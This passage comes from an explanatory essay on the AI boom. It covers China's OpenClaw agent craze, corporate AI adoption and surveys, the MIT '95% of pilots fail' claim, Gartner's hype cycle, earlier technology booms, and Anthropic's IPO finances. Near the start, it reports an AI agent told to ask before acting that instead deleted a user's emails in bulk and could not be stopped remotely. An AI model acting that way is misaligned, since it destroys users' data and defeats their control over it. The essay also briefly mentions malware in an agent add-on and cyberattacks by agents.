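Early adopters also take risks. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told her agent to ask before acting, but it deleted her emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An engineer found that an add-on in OpenClaw's official store contained a command that installed malware, which could steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

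Wasted effort was more common. An office administrator had a friend install OpenClaw and then could not think of anything to do with it. The installer who had spoken of anxiety had a copy that kept crashing and took two or three hours to repair each time. Fu was paying more than $100 a day to keep his running. Another user told KrASIA that "you have to put in 99% of the effort" to get 1% back, and that most of that 1% was feeling less anxious. Installers soon began offering to remove OpenClaw for 299 yuan, the same price they charged to install it.

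Some people found it useful for repetitive jobs. A client in foreign trade had it search social media for influencers and business leads. The installer whose copy crashed had wanted a summary of cryptocurrency news at exactly ten each morning, which almost no other product could deliver. For a single search or document, an ordinary chatbot was usually cheaper and more reliable.

In mid-March, the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States. Tencent's simplified version, QClaw, reportedly passed several million users within a week of testing. The OpenClaw and QClaw figures must measure different things, and neither shows how many people were still using the software a month later. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the United States had more active copies than China, and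 that analysts thought people had overestimated the Chinese public's excitement.

Searches for OpenClaw peaked in March and had almost stopped by July, according to 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), a Chinese news item. The data came from Google, which few people in China can use, so they better reflect interest elsewhere. Visits to OpenClaw's page on GitHub, where developers share the program's code, are better evidence. They fell from a peak of about 28.8 million in April to under 10 million by late August, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a long Chinese article.

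Many of those users had not given up on agents. A rival, Hermes Agent, was gaining more than ten times as many new GitHub bookmarks each week as OpenClaw. Anthropic had also roughly doubled OpenClaw users' costs by stopping them from running it on an ordinary Claude subscription. Investors made 83 deals with Chinese agent companies in the first half of 2026, 131% more than a year earlier, before their interest declined too.

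Tencent announced in September that it would close QClaw on 24 December (TechNode, *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24*, 2026). Users could move their data to WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office work. 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributed the closure to business priorities rather than a technical failure. Most people had tried QClaw for free and soon stopped opening it, while offices were more likely to pay. 财新网's *腾讯智能体QClaw将停运 进一步整合AI办公入口* (2026) also described the closure as part of Tencent's focus on office products.

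The *Taipei Times* column was broadly right when it predicted in April that the consumer craze would probably burn out, and that the lasting benefits would go to AI companies through token sales, experience and business customers. People who queued in March because they thought agents would matter were also right. They had already paid the software companies and installers, but most of them gained little from being early, because by the end of August OpenClaw was much easier to install and office agents had improved.

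### What critics gain

People who criticise AI for a living have much the same incentives as those who promote it. A post that calls AI a fraud gets attention now, and the author rarely suffers much if it turns out to be wrong. People kept citing Zitron, for example, after he was wrong about Meta. A forecast that the AI bubble will burst "eventually" can't be proven wrong by any particular date, and neither can a forecast that AI will eventually transform every job.

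Critics also have a large potential audience, because half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI. These readers may enjoy and share a headline like *Aftermath*'s, which mocks the idea that a popular product would need paid fans. The headline's argument is still weak, because companies pay celebrities to advertise many products people already like.

Critics can earn money from books, newsletters, talks and donations, but the sums are probably much smaller, and few critics have budgets close to those of Google or Microsoft. This difference makes industry money more likely to shape what the public hears. It doesn't make an individual critic's claims more accurate, since even a modest income can matter a great deal to someone who depends on it.

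Turning down money is better evidence of sincerity than writing a post. Some creators refused AI companies' offers, and one told Shibu that he could not support something that would make it harder for "normal people to make a living". Refusing may still be in a creator's interest, because one whose followers dislike AI could lose more by accepting the fee than by refusing it.

Subscriptions could make both critics and enthusiasts more careful than viral posts do. The programmer Simon Willison charges $10 a month for early access to a newsletter about AI. Its August 2026 edition covered both cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and the games he had made with new models (Willison, 2026). Readers who follow bad advice can cancel their subscriptions. But this encourages care only if readers test the advice, and some subscribers to any newsletter, for or against AI, pay mainly to have their views confirmed.

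## Why do organisations adopt AI before they know what it is worth?

Organisations can test AI better than individuals can, because they keep accounts and employ enough people to compare one team with another. Most have adopted it without clear results. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. If both figures cover the same firms, at most about one adopter in six had noticed an effect. A British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford University programme, none of which sells AI, funded the research.

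### Copying, covering and experimenting

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations facing uncertainty copy peers they regard as successful or legitimate. In this imitative adoption, a firm takes up a technology because similar firms have done so, not because anyone has measured its value. A bank without an AI strategy looks badly run if all its rivals have one, whatever those strategies achieve. Eric Abrahamson, who studied management fashions, added that managers need to appear up to date, and that consultants and business schools supply them with techniques to adopt. Unlike copying in an information cascade, imitative adoption can benefit a firm even when everyone suspects that nobody knows what the technology is worth.

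The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model of reputational herding deals with the manager's reputation instead of the firm's. In the model, good managers respond to the same real evidence, so they tend to agree, even when that evidence misleads them. Bad managers guess, so their choices vary. A manager who makes a mistake alone therefore looks like a guesser, while one who makes the same mistake as everyone else may just have been unlucky.

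Suppose half of all managers are good. The good ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the bad ones toss a coin. A manager decides whether to buy an AI system after a rival has decided. The board later learns who was right, and assumes that both followed their own judgement. It then revises its initial estimate of a 50% chance that its manager is good.

| Manager's decision | Same choice as the rival | Different choice |
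|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 65% | 53% |
| Turned out wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager who agrees with a rival looks better whatever the outcome, so managers have a reason to copy rivals even when their own information favours a different decision.

The option view reflects better on managers. Running a small trial today gives the firm the knowledge it needs to invest heavily later if the technology proves worthwhile. Like an individual's early start, these trials can be worthwhile even when most of them fail, provided the firm can stop the failures cheaply and learn from them.

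If firms are buying options, we would expect most of their spending to be small and easy to cancel, and we would expect them to expand what works. If they are imitating other firms, they would care more about having a visible project than about measuring it. If executives are following each other to protect their reputations, the effect should be strongest among hired executives who answer to a board, and they should all change direction at about the same time.

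### What executives say they fear

Fear of falling behind is common, but people have exaggerated the best-known figure on it. In early 2025, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries (IBM, 2025), and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. UnHerd reported this as most having bought AI to avoid missing out and not because they expected productivity gains. But the finding was about "some technologies", and 65% of the same executives said their organisations chose AI projects by return on investment. Only 37% thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

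IBM, which sells AI and advice about it, was encouraging the fear that its study measured. In the foreword, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who weren't using AI were making "a conscious business decision not to compete". Other sellers had done the same, according to the research company S&P Global (2025), which surveyed 1,006 people. It wrote that in 2024 the vendors' message divided organisations into "haves" and "have-nots", and senior executives strove to be among the haves.

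Many chief executives also say that their own jobs are at stake. In a survey of 500 in Europe and the United States, 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Harris Poll ran the survey for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Dataiku paid for another round in early 2026, with 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries, and the figure was 80%, according to Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). The two rounds covered different sets of countries, so the rise may not be real. The 2026 press release also gives the share of chief executives under pressure from their boards as both 62% and 67%.

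The consultancy BCG, which advises companies on AI, got a much lower number in its *AI Radar 2026* (2026), where half of 640 chief executives said their job stability depended on getting AI right. The 30-point gap suggests that the survey wording matters a great deal. In Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 74% of 600 chief information officers said their role would be at risk without measurable gains.

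These fears only partly fit reputational herding. They give executives a reason to adopt, but in the model, failing along with everyone else is fairly safe, whereas these executives expect boards to punish them for failing at something nearly all their peers are trying. A better test would be to ask boards whether they would forgive a failure that competitors shared.

In the 2026 Dataiku survey, 65% of chief executives worried more about investing too much in AI than too little. A shift like this could come from herding, because caution becomes the safe choice once others are cautious, or from experience with disappointing vendors.

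### What firms actually spend

Spending is better evidence than stated fears, and most firms spend little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks ran the main survey. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $300,000. More than half the money went on subscriptions, services and training, which are much easier to cancel than a data centre.

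The *AI Survey Appendix* puts median AI spending across all firms at $35,000, when median revenue was $46 million. This looks like buying an option, since a firm that risks less than a thousandth of its revenue doesn't need proof that AI will work. However, a subscription is also a cheap way to look modern, so small budgets don't rule out the possibility that firms are copying each other.

The firms that did not adopt AI help to separate the two explanations. Their main reasons included untrained staff, privacy, and doubts about whether the technology was mature enough to be useful, so many managers evidently felt able to wait. Baslandze and colleagues also cite work by Menkhoff showing that firms become more likely to adopt AI after receiving information about its effect on productivity, which would not happen if they were only imitating others.

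The mean planned investment was $8.3 million, more than 200 times the median, because a few firms planned to spend very large sums. About 30% of the larger firms planned to spend over $1 million. The option view explains budgets of this size less easily, unless earlier trials had gone well.

### Orders to staff and claims to investors

Many employees use AI because someone above them wants it. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, IBM (2026) found that 80% had chief executives pushing an AI transformation. In the same survey, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. That is awkward for the option view, since a firm can't learn much from trials it doesn't know about. (IBM sells tools for keeping track of AI, so the finding suits it.)

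Some of these orders reach individual employees. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone, and said that AI use would count in performance reviews. Lütke founded Shopify and controls about 40% of its votes, so he probably wasn't acting out of fear of the board. The policy makes people experiment, which may be worthwhile. But usage is a poor measure of value, because an employee facing a usage target or a leaderboard of token use can do well by giving an agent pointless work. The executives in the NBER summary used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week on average.

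Announcing plans to use AI can raise a company's share price before anyone has used the technology. In January 2023 shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's technology for its quizzes. An executive who owns shares might therefore be in a hurry to make a similar announcement, although one dramatic case doesn't show how investors usually react.

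A few firms have lied. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 between them over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

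The option view can't explain these cases, because a firm that only pretends to use AI gets the reputation without the knowledge. But we can't tell from them how common exaggeration is, because regulators tend to pursue claims they can prove false, and a company that buys a few subscriptions and calls itself "AI-first" has probably broken no law.

### The business of judging promises

Few companies can test every AI product on offer, so many pay industry analysts to tell them which promises are credible. Gartner, the best-known analyst firm, sells research and advice, and its analysts answer questions from clients deciding what to buy. Its "Magic Quadrant" charts rate competing vendors on their ability to deliver and the quality of their plans, while its hype cycles assess whole technologies.

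Pollock and Williams spent years observing analysts and the specialists vendors employ to deal with them. They found that much of the important work happens in private, where a vendor briefs analysts on its plans, the analysts question it, and both sides negotiate how to describe the product. The buyer then sees the result as a position on a chart. Pollock and Williams call this "tamed hype", because it turns loose excitement into something a manager can put in a budget proposal. They also found that decision-makers relied heavily on these charts, even though newer tools can measure public attention to a technology directly.

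A chart of vendor ratings from a firm such as Gartner costs less than a pilot project, so buying the chart can be a sensible way to learn about vendors. A manager whose purchase fails can also defend the decision by pointing out that Gartner rated the vendor highly. But thousands of buyers see the same chart, so their agreement on a product is weak evidence that it is good.

Analysts can dampen enthusiasm as well as spread it. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did so. Both numbers were useful to buyers but hard for them to check. Gartner also sells its services to vendors, which gives it an interest in staying on good terms with the companies it rates.

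### The 95% claim

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (August 2025) gave sceptical managers a statistic of their own to cite. News outlets citing the study reported that 95% of company AI pilots were failing. NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, develops ways for AI agents to work together.

The researchers conducted 52 interviews, surveyed 153 senior leaders, and examined 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. The "failing" 95% therefore included the 80% that had never run a pilot, and a quarter of the organisations that had run one succeeded.

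The researchers made the problem worse by writing that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, quoted in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025), pointed out that a project could miss that standard and still bring some return. The remaining 5% also left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed.

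Some critics then proposed a figure that was only slightly better. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode attacking the claim, said the headline should have been that a quarter of custom AI projects rapidly turn a profit. But a project counted as successful if a user reported a lasting gain in productivity, which users can misjudge and which doesn't always lead to a profit. Wiblin also thinks the percentages came from the 52 interviews alone. If so, only about ten organisations had run pilots and two or three had succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 10% to over half.

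Raynovich argued that a 95% failure rate was impossible because his company had collected more than 130 cases of firms reporting gains. He admitted that the collection favoured successes, but not that this invalidates his argument, since 130 successes could be found even among thousands of failures.

The claim spread mainly because it had MIT's name on it. On 18 August, Fortune (2025) said the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report. Forbes and Inc. ran similar headlines. Readers had to request the report through an online form, so many people who shared the number probably hadn't seen the report. In December Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, described it as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work", but UnHerd was still citing "an MIT study" in February 2026.

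Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute argued that the 95% figure also suited people who already thought AI was a bubble. Three days after the first article, Kahn (2025) blamed the report for that week's fall in technology shares in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, though Altman's remarks about overexcited investors probably contributed too.

The four people who produced the figure, which sceptics used as their best evidence against AI, were trying to sell AI. They argued that pilots failed because most tools couldn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommended agents that could, preferably bought from outside the company, and named NANDA as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four were developing or selling this kind of technology, and the report did not disclose the conflict of interest.

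One lawyer said in an interview that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because it gave her better results. Another interviewee, a head of procurement, received so many offers of AI products that the company relied on peers' recommendations. Relying on peers may be imitation, but asking someone who has used a product is also a good way to learn about it.

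Executives asked to divide a hypothetical $100 of AI spending gave about half to sales and marketing. MIT NANDA thought back-office savings were often larger but harder to show to a board. This is the best hint in its report that reputation is a motive for adopting AI, though it comes from a small and unrepresentative group.

### Better evidence on returns

Large surveys also suggest that returns were modest in 2025. In an IBM survey, chief executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and that 16% had spread across the whole company. IBM sells AI, so this unflattering result is a little more credible. Some of the other 75% may have earned less than managers had hoped or not had time to pay off, so they did not necessarily lose money.

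Finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues directly estimated that AI raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.6%. The researchers think the gap mostly reflects better quality and revenue that has yet to arrive. It could also reflect wishful thinking, as with the programmers who felt faster than they were, and the survey can't show which explanation is right. The gains were associated mainly with new products and better ways of reaching customers, rather than with job cuts.

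Companies kept expanding their use of AI in 2026, although most had yet to see significant results, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The share of respondents whose organisations used it in at least three business functions rose from 51% to 56%. Trying again after a failed pilot was often reasonable, even though a strict version of the option view implies waiting for results before expanding. The tools were improving so fast that a failure in early 2025 was a poor guide to what the same project could achieve a year later.

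The low returns are partly out of date for the same reason. Both independent surveys had finished by January 2026, before agents could do much of what they can do now. Even then, executives in the NBER summary forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, compared with an estimated 0.29% over the previous three. American executives forecast 2.3%, while about 3,000 American employees expected 0.9%. The executives also thought AI would reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, whereas the employees thought it would increase it by 0.5%.

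## How does the AI boom compare with earlier technology booms?

Executives who have seen little return from AI but expect more within three years may be at a stage that is common in the adoption of new technologies. The best-known picture of such stages is the Gartner hype cycle, a curve that Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 for a single research report. Clients and colleagues liked it, and Gartner soon began publishing new versions every year.

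Time runs along the bottom of the chart and expectations run up the side. A technology is supposed to move through five stages:

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, often before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
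4. Slope of Enlightenment: companies learn what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear.
5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Gartner describes the chart as "an objective map" that can keep a buyer from adopting something too early or giving up on it too soon.

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the Peak, while generative AI was already in the Trough (BigDATAwire, 2025). In January 2026, Gartner (2026) said that AI as a whole would be in the Trough throughout the year, but Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put agentic AI (agents and the software that supports them) at the Peak.

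These placements are hard to reconcile. Agents run on generative models, so much the same product can appear at the top or the bottom of the curve, depending on its label. In the January announcement, Gartner also forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise by 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion, which seems inconsistent with disillusionment. Gartner could reply that technology companies building data centres were driving the increase, while the Trough reflects the expectations of ordinary corporate buyers. The modest returns that executives reported around that time support this reading. If so, AI's position on the chart depends on whose expectations Gartner chooses to plot.

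### Attention and maturity

In their 2008 book *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino explained the shape as a combination of two curves. Attention rises quickly and then falls. Maturity, or how well the technology works in practice, rises slowly and then levels off. The left side of the chart mostly follows attention, and the right side mostly follows maturity.

The main criticism of the hype cycle is that it adds together two curves, attention and maturity, that measure different things. A researcher might estimate people's attention to a product by counting news stories, and the product's maturity by how often it fails. These measures have no common unit, so they can't be added, and Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement.

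Even if attention and maturity were measured in the same unit, a trough would appear only if attention fell faster than maturity rose. In the invented numbers below, two technologies receive the same burst of attention.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to either technology | 20 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Maturity, slow technology | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
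| Sum, slow technology | 20 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Maturity, fast technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 110 |
| Sum, fast technology | 20 | 70 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The slow technology peaks in year 3 and reaches its trough in year 5. The fast one has no trough, although people lose interest in it just as quickly.

Researchers who have looked for Gartner's hype cycle in real cases have mostly found little support for it. In 2013, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet phone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns of hype varied a great deal. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how hopes for particular projects interacted with broader hopes for the field. In 2016, Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own reports for technologies that had passed through the stages. They found inconsistencies and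 suggested that researchers build peaks and disappointments into other models instead. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts published since 2000. He found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early.

In August 2024, when AI seemed to be losing its appeal, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency and then to widespread use. It also found that six in ten of the technologies that fall into despondency never recover.

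In 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, which few technologies in a trough can match. That was much better evidence about whether generative AI would recover than the last average, which alone would have implied a 40% chance. That estimate would have been a reasonable starting point for a technology nobody had tried.

A recovery in expectations doesn't prove that a technology has matured either. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in 2026 that social dynamics alone can produce the whole hype curve, including the upturn. So enthusiasts who said in 2025 that AI would recover because it was in the trough were reasoning about as badly as sceptics who said it was finished because it had peaked.

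### Four earlier booms

Particular booms may be a better guide than an average curve. The table asks the same questions about four of them and about LLMs.

| Boom | How uncertain was the value? | Could ordinary people try it? | Who could invest? | How much revenue was there? | What remained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Trains worked, but nobody knew which new lines would pay | Yes, for the price of a ticket | Anyone who could afford a deposit on shares | Substantial and growing | Much of a national network |
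| Expert systems, 1980s | High outside a few narrow tasks | Hardly ever | Mainly companies, governments and venture investors | Billions of dollars by 1988, mostly from organisations | Rule-based business software |
| Internet, 1990s | High, because few firms knew how to profit from it | Yes | Almost anyone | Large for equipment makers, tiny for many new firms | Cables, habits and a few giant companies |
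| Cryptocurrency, since 2009 | Very high, and still disputed | Yes, mainly by buying some | Almost anyone | Mostly fees from trading | Coins, exchanges and some payment services |
| LLMs, since 2022 | Falling for ability, high for profits | Yes, often for free | Mostly private investors at first, now the public too | Large and growing fast | Not yet known |

**Railways.** The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had shown since 1830 that steam trains could carry passengers at a profit. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845. Buyers paid a small deposit and promised the rest in instalments during construction, so they could promise far more money than they had. In 1846 alone Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line, and companies never built about a third of the railways it had approved. When companies called in the instalments, many investors had to sell other shares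 to pay, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

Passengers and freight customers did much better than the shareholders. The railway projects of 1844 to 1846 produced about 6,000 miles of line, more than half the length of Britain's present network. The investors were right about the technology, but they paid too much for it and financed several lines where the traffic could support only one.

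**Expert systems and the AI winters.** An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, picked compatible parts for computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI, XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

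Then buyers found that large sets of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their writers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, because ordinary workstations could now do the same work for less. This began the second AI winter. The first had come in the 1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and the government cut most of its funding for the field.

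In 2025 companies complained that AI tools couldn't adapt to their work, much as buyers of expert systems had. But an expert system contained only what people had written into it, and each new rule made the next one harder to add. LLMs have become more general as developers have trained them for longer. Expert systems also had almost no users outside large organisations, so when those customers lost faith, the industry had almost nobody else to sell to.

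The AI winters show that too much doubt can be a mistake, as well as too much enthusiasm. Funders were rightly disappointed by what the AI programs of the 1970s could do, but this led many of them to give up on neural networks, the technique that LLMs now use. Neural networks received very little funding, and they needed much more computing power than anyone then had.

**The internet.** The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked in March 2000, fell by 78% over the next two and a half years, and took until 2015 to recover. The online shop Pets.com raised $82.5 million by going public in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

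Telecommunications companies lost much more than the online shops did, partly because of one statistic. WorldCom, a large network operator, encouraged the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been roughly true only briefly in the mid-1990s. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at the telephone company AT&T, then estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic grows about 158-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only fourfold if it doubles every year. Companies laid cable for the faster rate and traffic grew at something like the slower one, so most of the fibre lay unused for years. It later carried cheap video and phone calls.

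**Cryptocurrency.** Bitcoin reached about $69,000 in November 2021, was below $17,000 a year later, and has since passed its old record. For most people, trying a cryptocurrency meant buying some, so using the product and investing in it were the same act, and users usually had a good experience when the price rose. Exchanges' revenue also depended on the price, because people trade much less when prices fall. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, took in $7.8 billion in 2021 and $3.2 billion in 2022.

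Critics who compare AI with cryptocurrency have a point about how the two are promoted. In December 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. BuzzFeed's shares made a similar jump in 2023. The comparison is much weaker for the products. A programmer whose AI agent has fixed a bug benefits from the fix whatever happens to share prices, while much of cryptocurrency's appeal is speculative, though it has other uses, such as sending money abroad.

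### Which innovations produce bubbles

Four famous booms can't reveal what causes a bubble, because they leave out the technologies that spread quietly. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland tried to correct for this in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They compared dozens of major innovations, some of which produced a speculative bubble and some of which did not. Bubbles were more likely under four conditions:

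- People were very uncertain about how the innovation would make money.
- Investors could buy shares in companies that specialised in it, which traders call "pure plays".
- Many inexperienced people were investing.
- The innovation made a good story.

Radio in the 1920s met all four conditions. Nobody was sure how broadcasting would pay for itself, and investors could bet on it by buying shares in the Radio Corporation of America, whose price soared and then collapsed after 1929. When a large company with many other products develops a technology, the company's share price follows people's hopes for that technology less closely.

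In October 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* that AI scored eight out of eight on a scale based on these conditions. The leading model developers were still private, so the public mostly invested through chipmakers and cloud companies. That changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that the company had set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary investors. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) called Anthropic the first exclusively AI company to go public, but China's MiniMax was already on the stock market during the OpenClaw craze.

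Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price but had lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon. One would expect swings like this when buyers agree that a company matters but disagree widely about its future profits.

The theory has two limits here. Goldfarb and Kirsch judged how uncertain people had been about technologies such as electric light long after the outcome was known, and knowing that there had been a bubble could easily have influenced their judgement. Their conditions also cover only investors' behaviour. Uncertainty about what LLMs can do has fallen a good deal since 2022, but uncertainty about who will profit from them has not, and uncertainty about profits is enough to support a bubble.

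### What the boom earns and spends

Anthropic's filings before the offering give an unusually clear view of an AI developer's finances. Nolan (2026) set out the main figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
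| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of the money came from customers who paid for the tokens they used rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). This revenue is therefore better evidence of use than a yearly contract, although some of the tokens were surely used for the pointless work that usage targets encourage.

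Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The operating loss came mainly from computing power that the company had rented at short notice and at high prices. It also included $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic had made an operating profit one quarter earlier, so Tangermann's description of it as "nowhere near profitable" is too strong.

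The spending commitments are a better reason to worry. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for another year, it would reach about $318 billion a year, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. Whether they are reckless depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which had just fallen by two-thirds.

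Gartner (2026) calculated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced spending and financing and earn a 12% return. It warned that they might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of their investment. The $8.5 trillion is 125 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. This estimate assumes that companies will carry out everything they have announced, but companies in trouble usually cancel projects.

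The boom's effect on the American economy has been smaller than many people think. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). That is more than the country spent at the height of the telecommunications boom, but well below the nearly 7% of national income that Britain spent on railways in 1847, by Odlyzko's estimate.

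Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the extra data centres, and found that they had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was small mostly because much of the spending went on imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so a server bought from abroad adds to investment and is then subtracted as an import. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and about three-quarters of that increase went on imports, which leaves roughly 0.3%.

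Some estimates of AI's contribution to growth are larger. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about two-thirds of growth over three quarters, but that figure includes software and appears to count investment before subtracting imports. Furman's own earlier calculation may have added to the impression that AI accounts for most growth. As reported in Lichtenberg (2025), *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, it attributed nearly all American growth in early 2025 to data centres and information technology. The calculation describes where growth appeared in the national accounts and cannot show how the economy would have fared without AI.

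Rising share prices had a comparable effect, because people who feel richer spend more, and including this effect brought Furman's total to about 0.6% of GDP. Seven companies accounted for two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. If both the construction and the share gains vanished, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year, an unpleasant slowdown but not a recession. However, models of this kind are poor at capturing panics, and Furman calls his result the output of one model rather than the truth.

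These estimates cover spending on AI but not what people produce with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effects on national productivity were small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably had older causes. A productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect large and lasting effects later, though the data can't yet confirm that forecast.

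### Overpriced and useful

The question "Is AI a bubble?" combines a question about prices with one about technology. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, shows that the two can have different answers. In March 2000 investors valued it at about $555 billion, roughly 29 times its yearly revenue. They were right that the internet would need a huge amount of such equipment, and Cisco's revenue tripled over the next 25 years, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 price until December 2025.

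On its first day of trading, Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The similarity to Cisco doesn't predict how Anthropic will fare, because Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, while Cisco's had grown by about half. If Anthropic's revenue quadrupled, the same valuation would be seven or eight times revenue.

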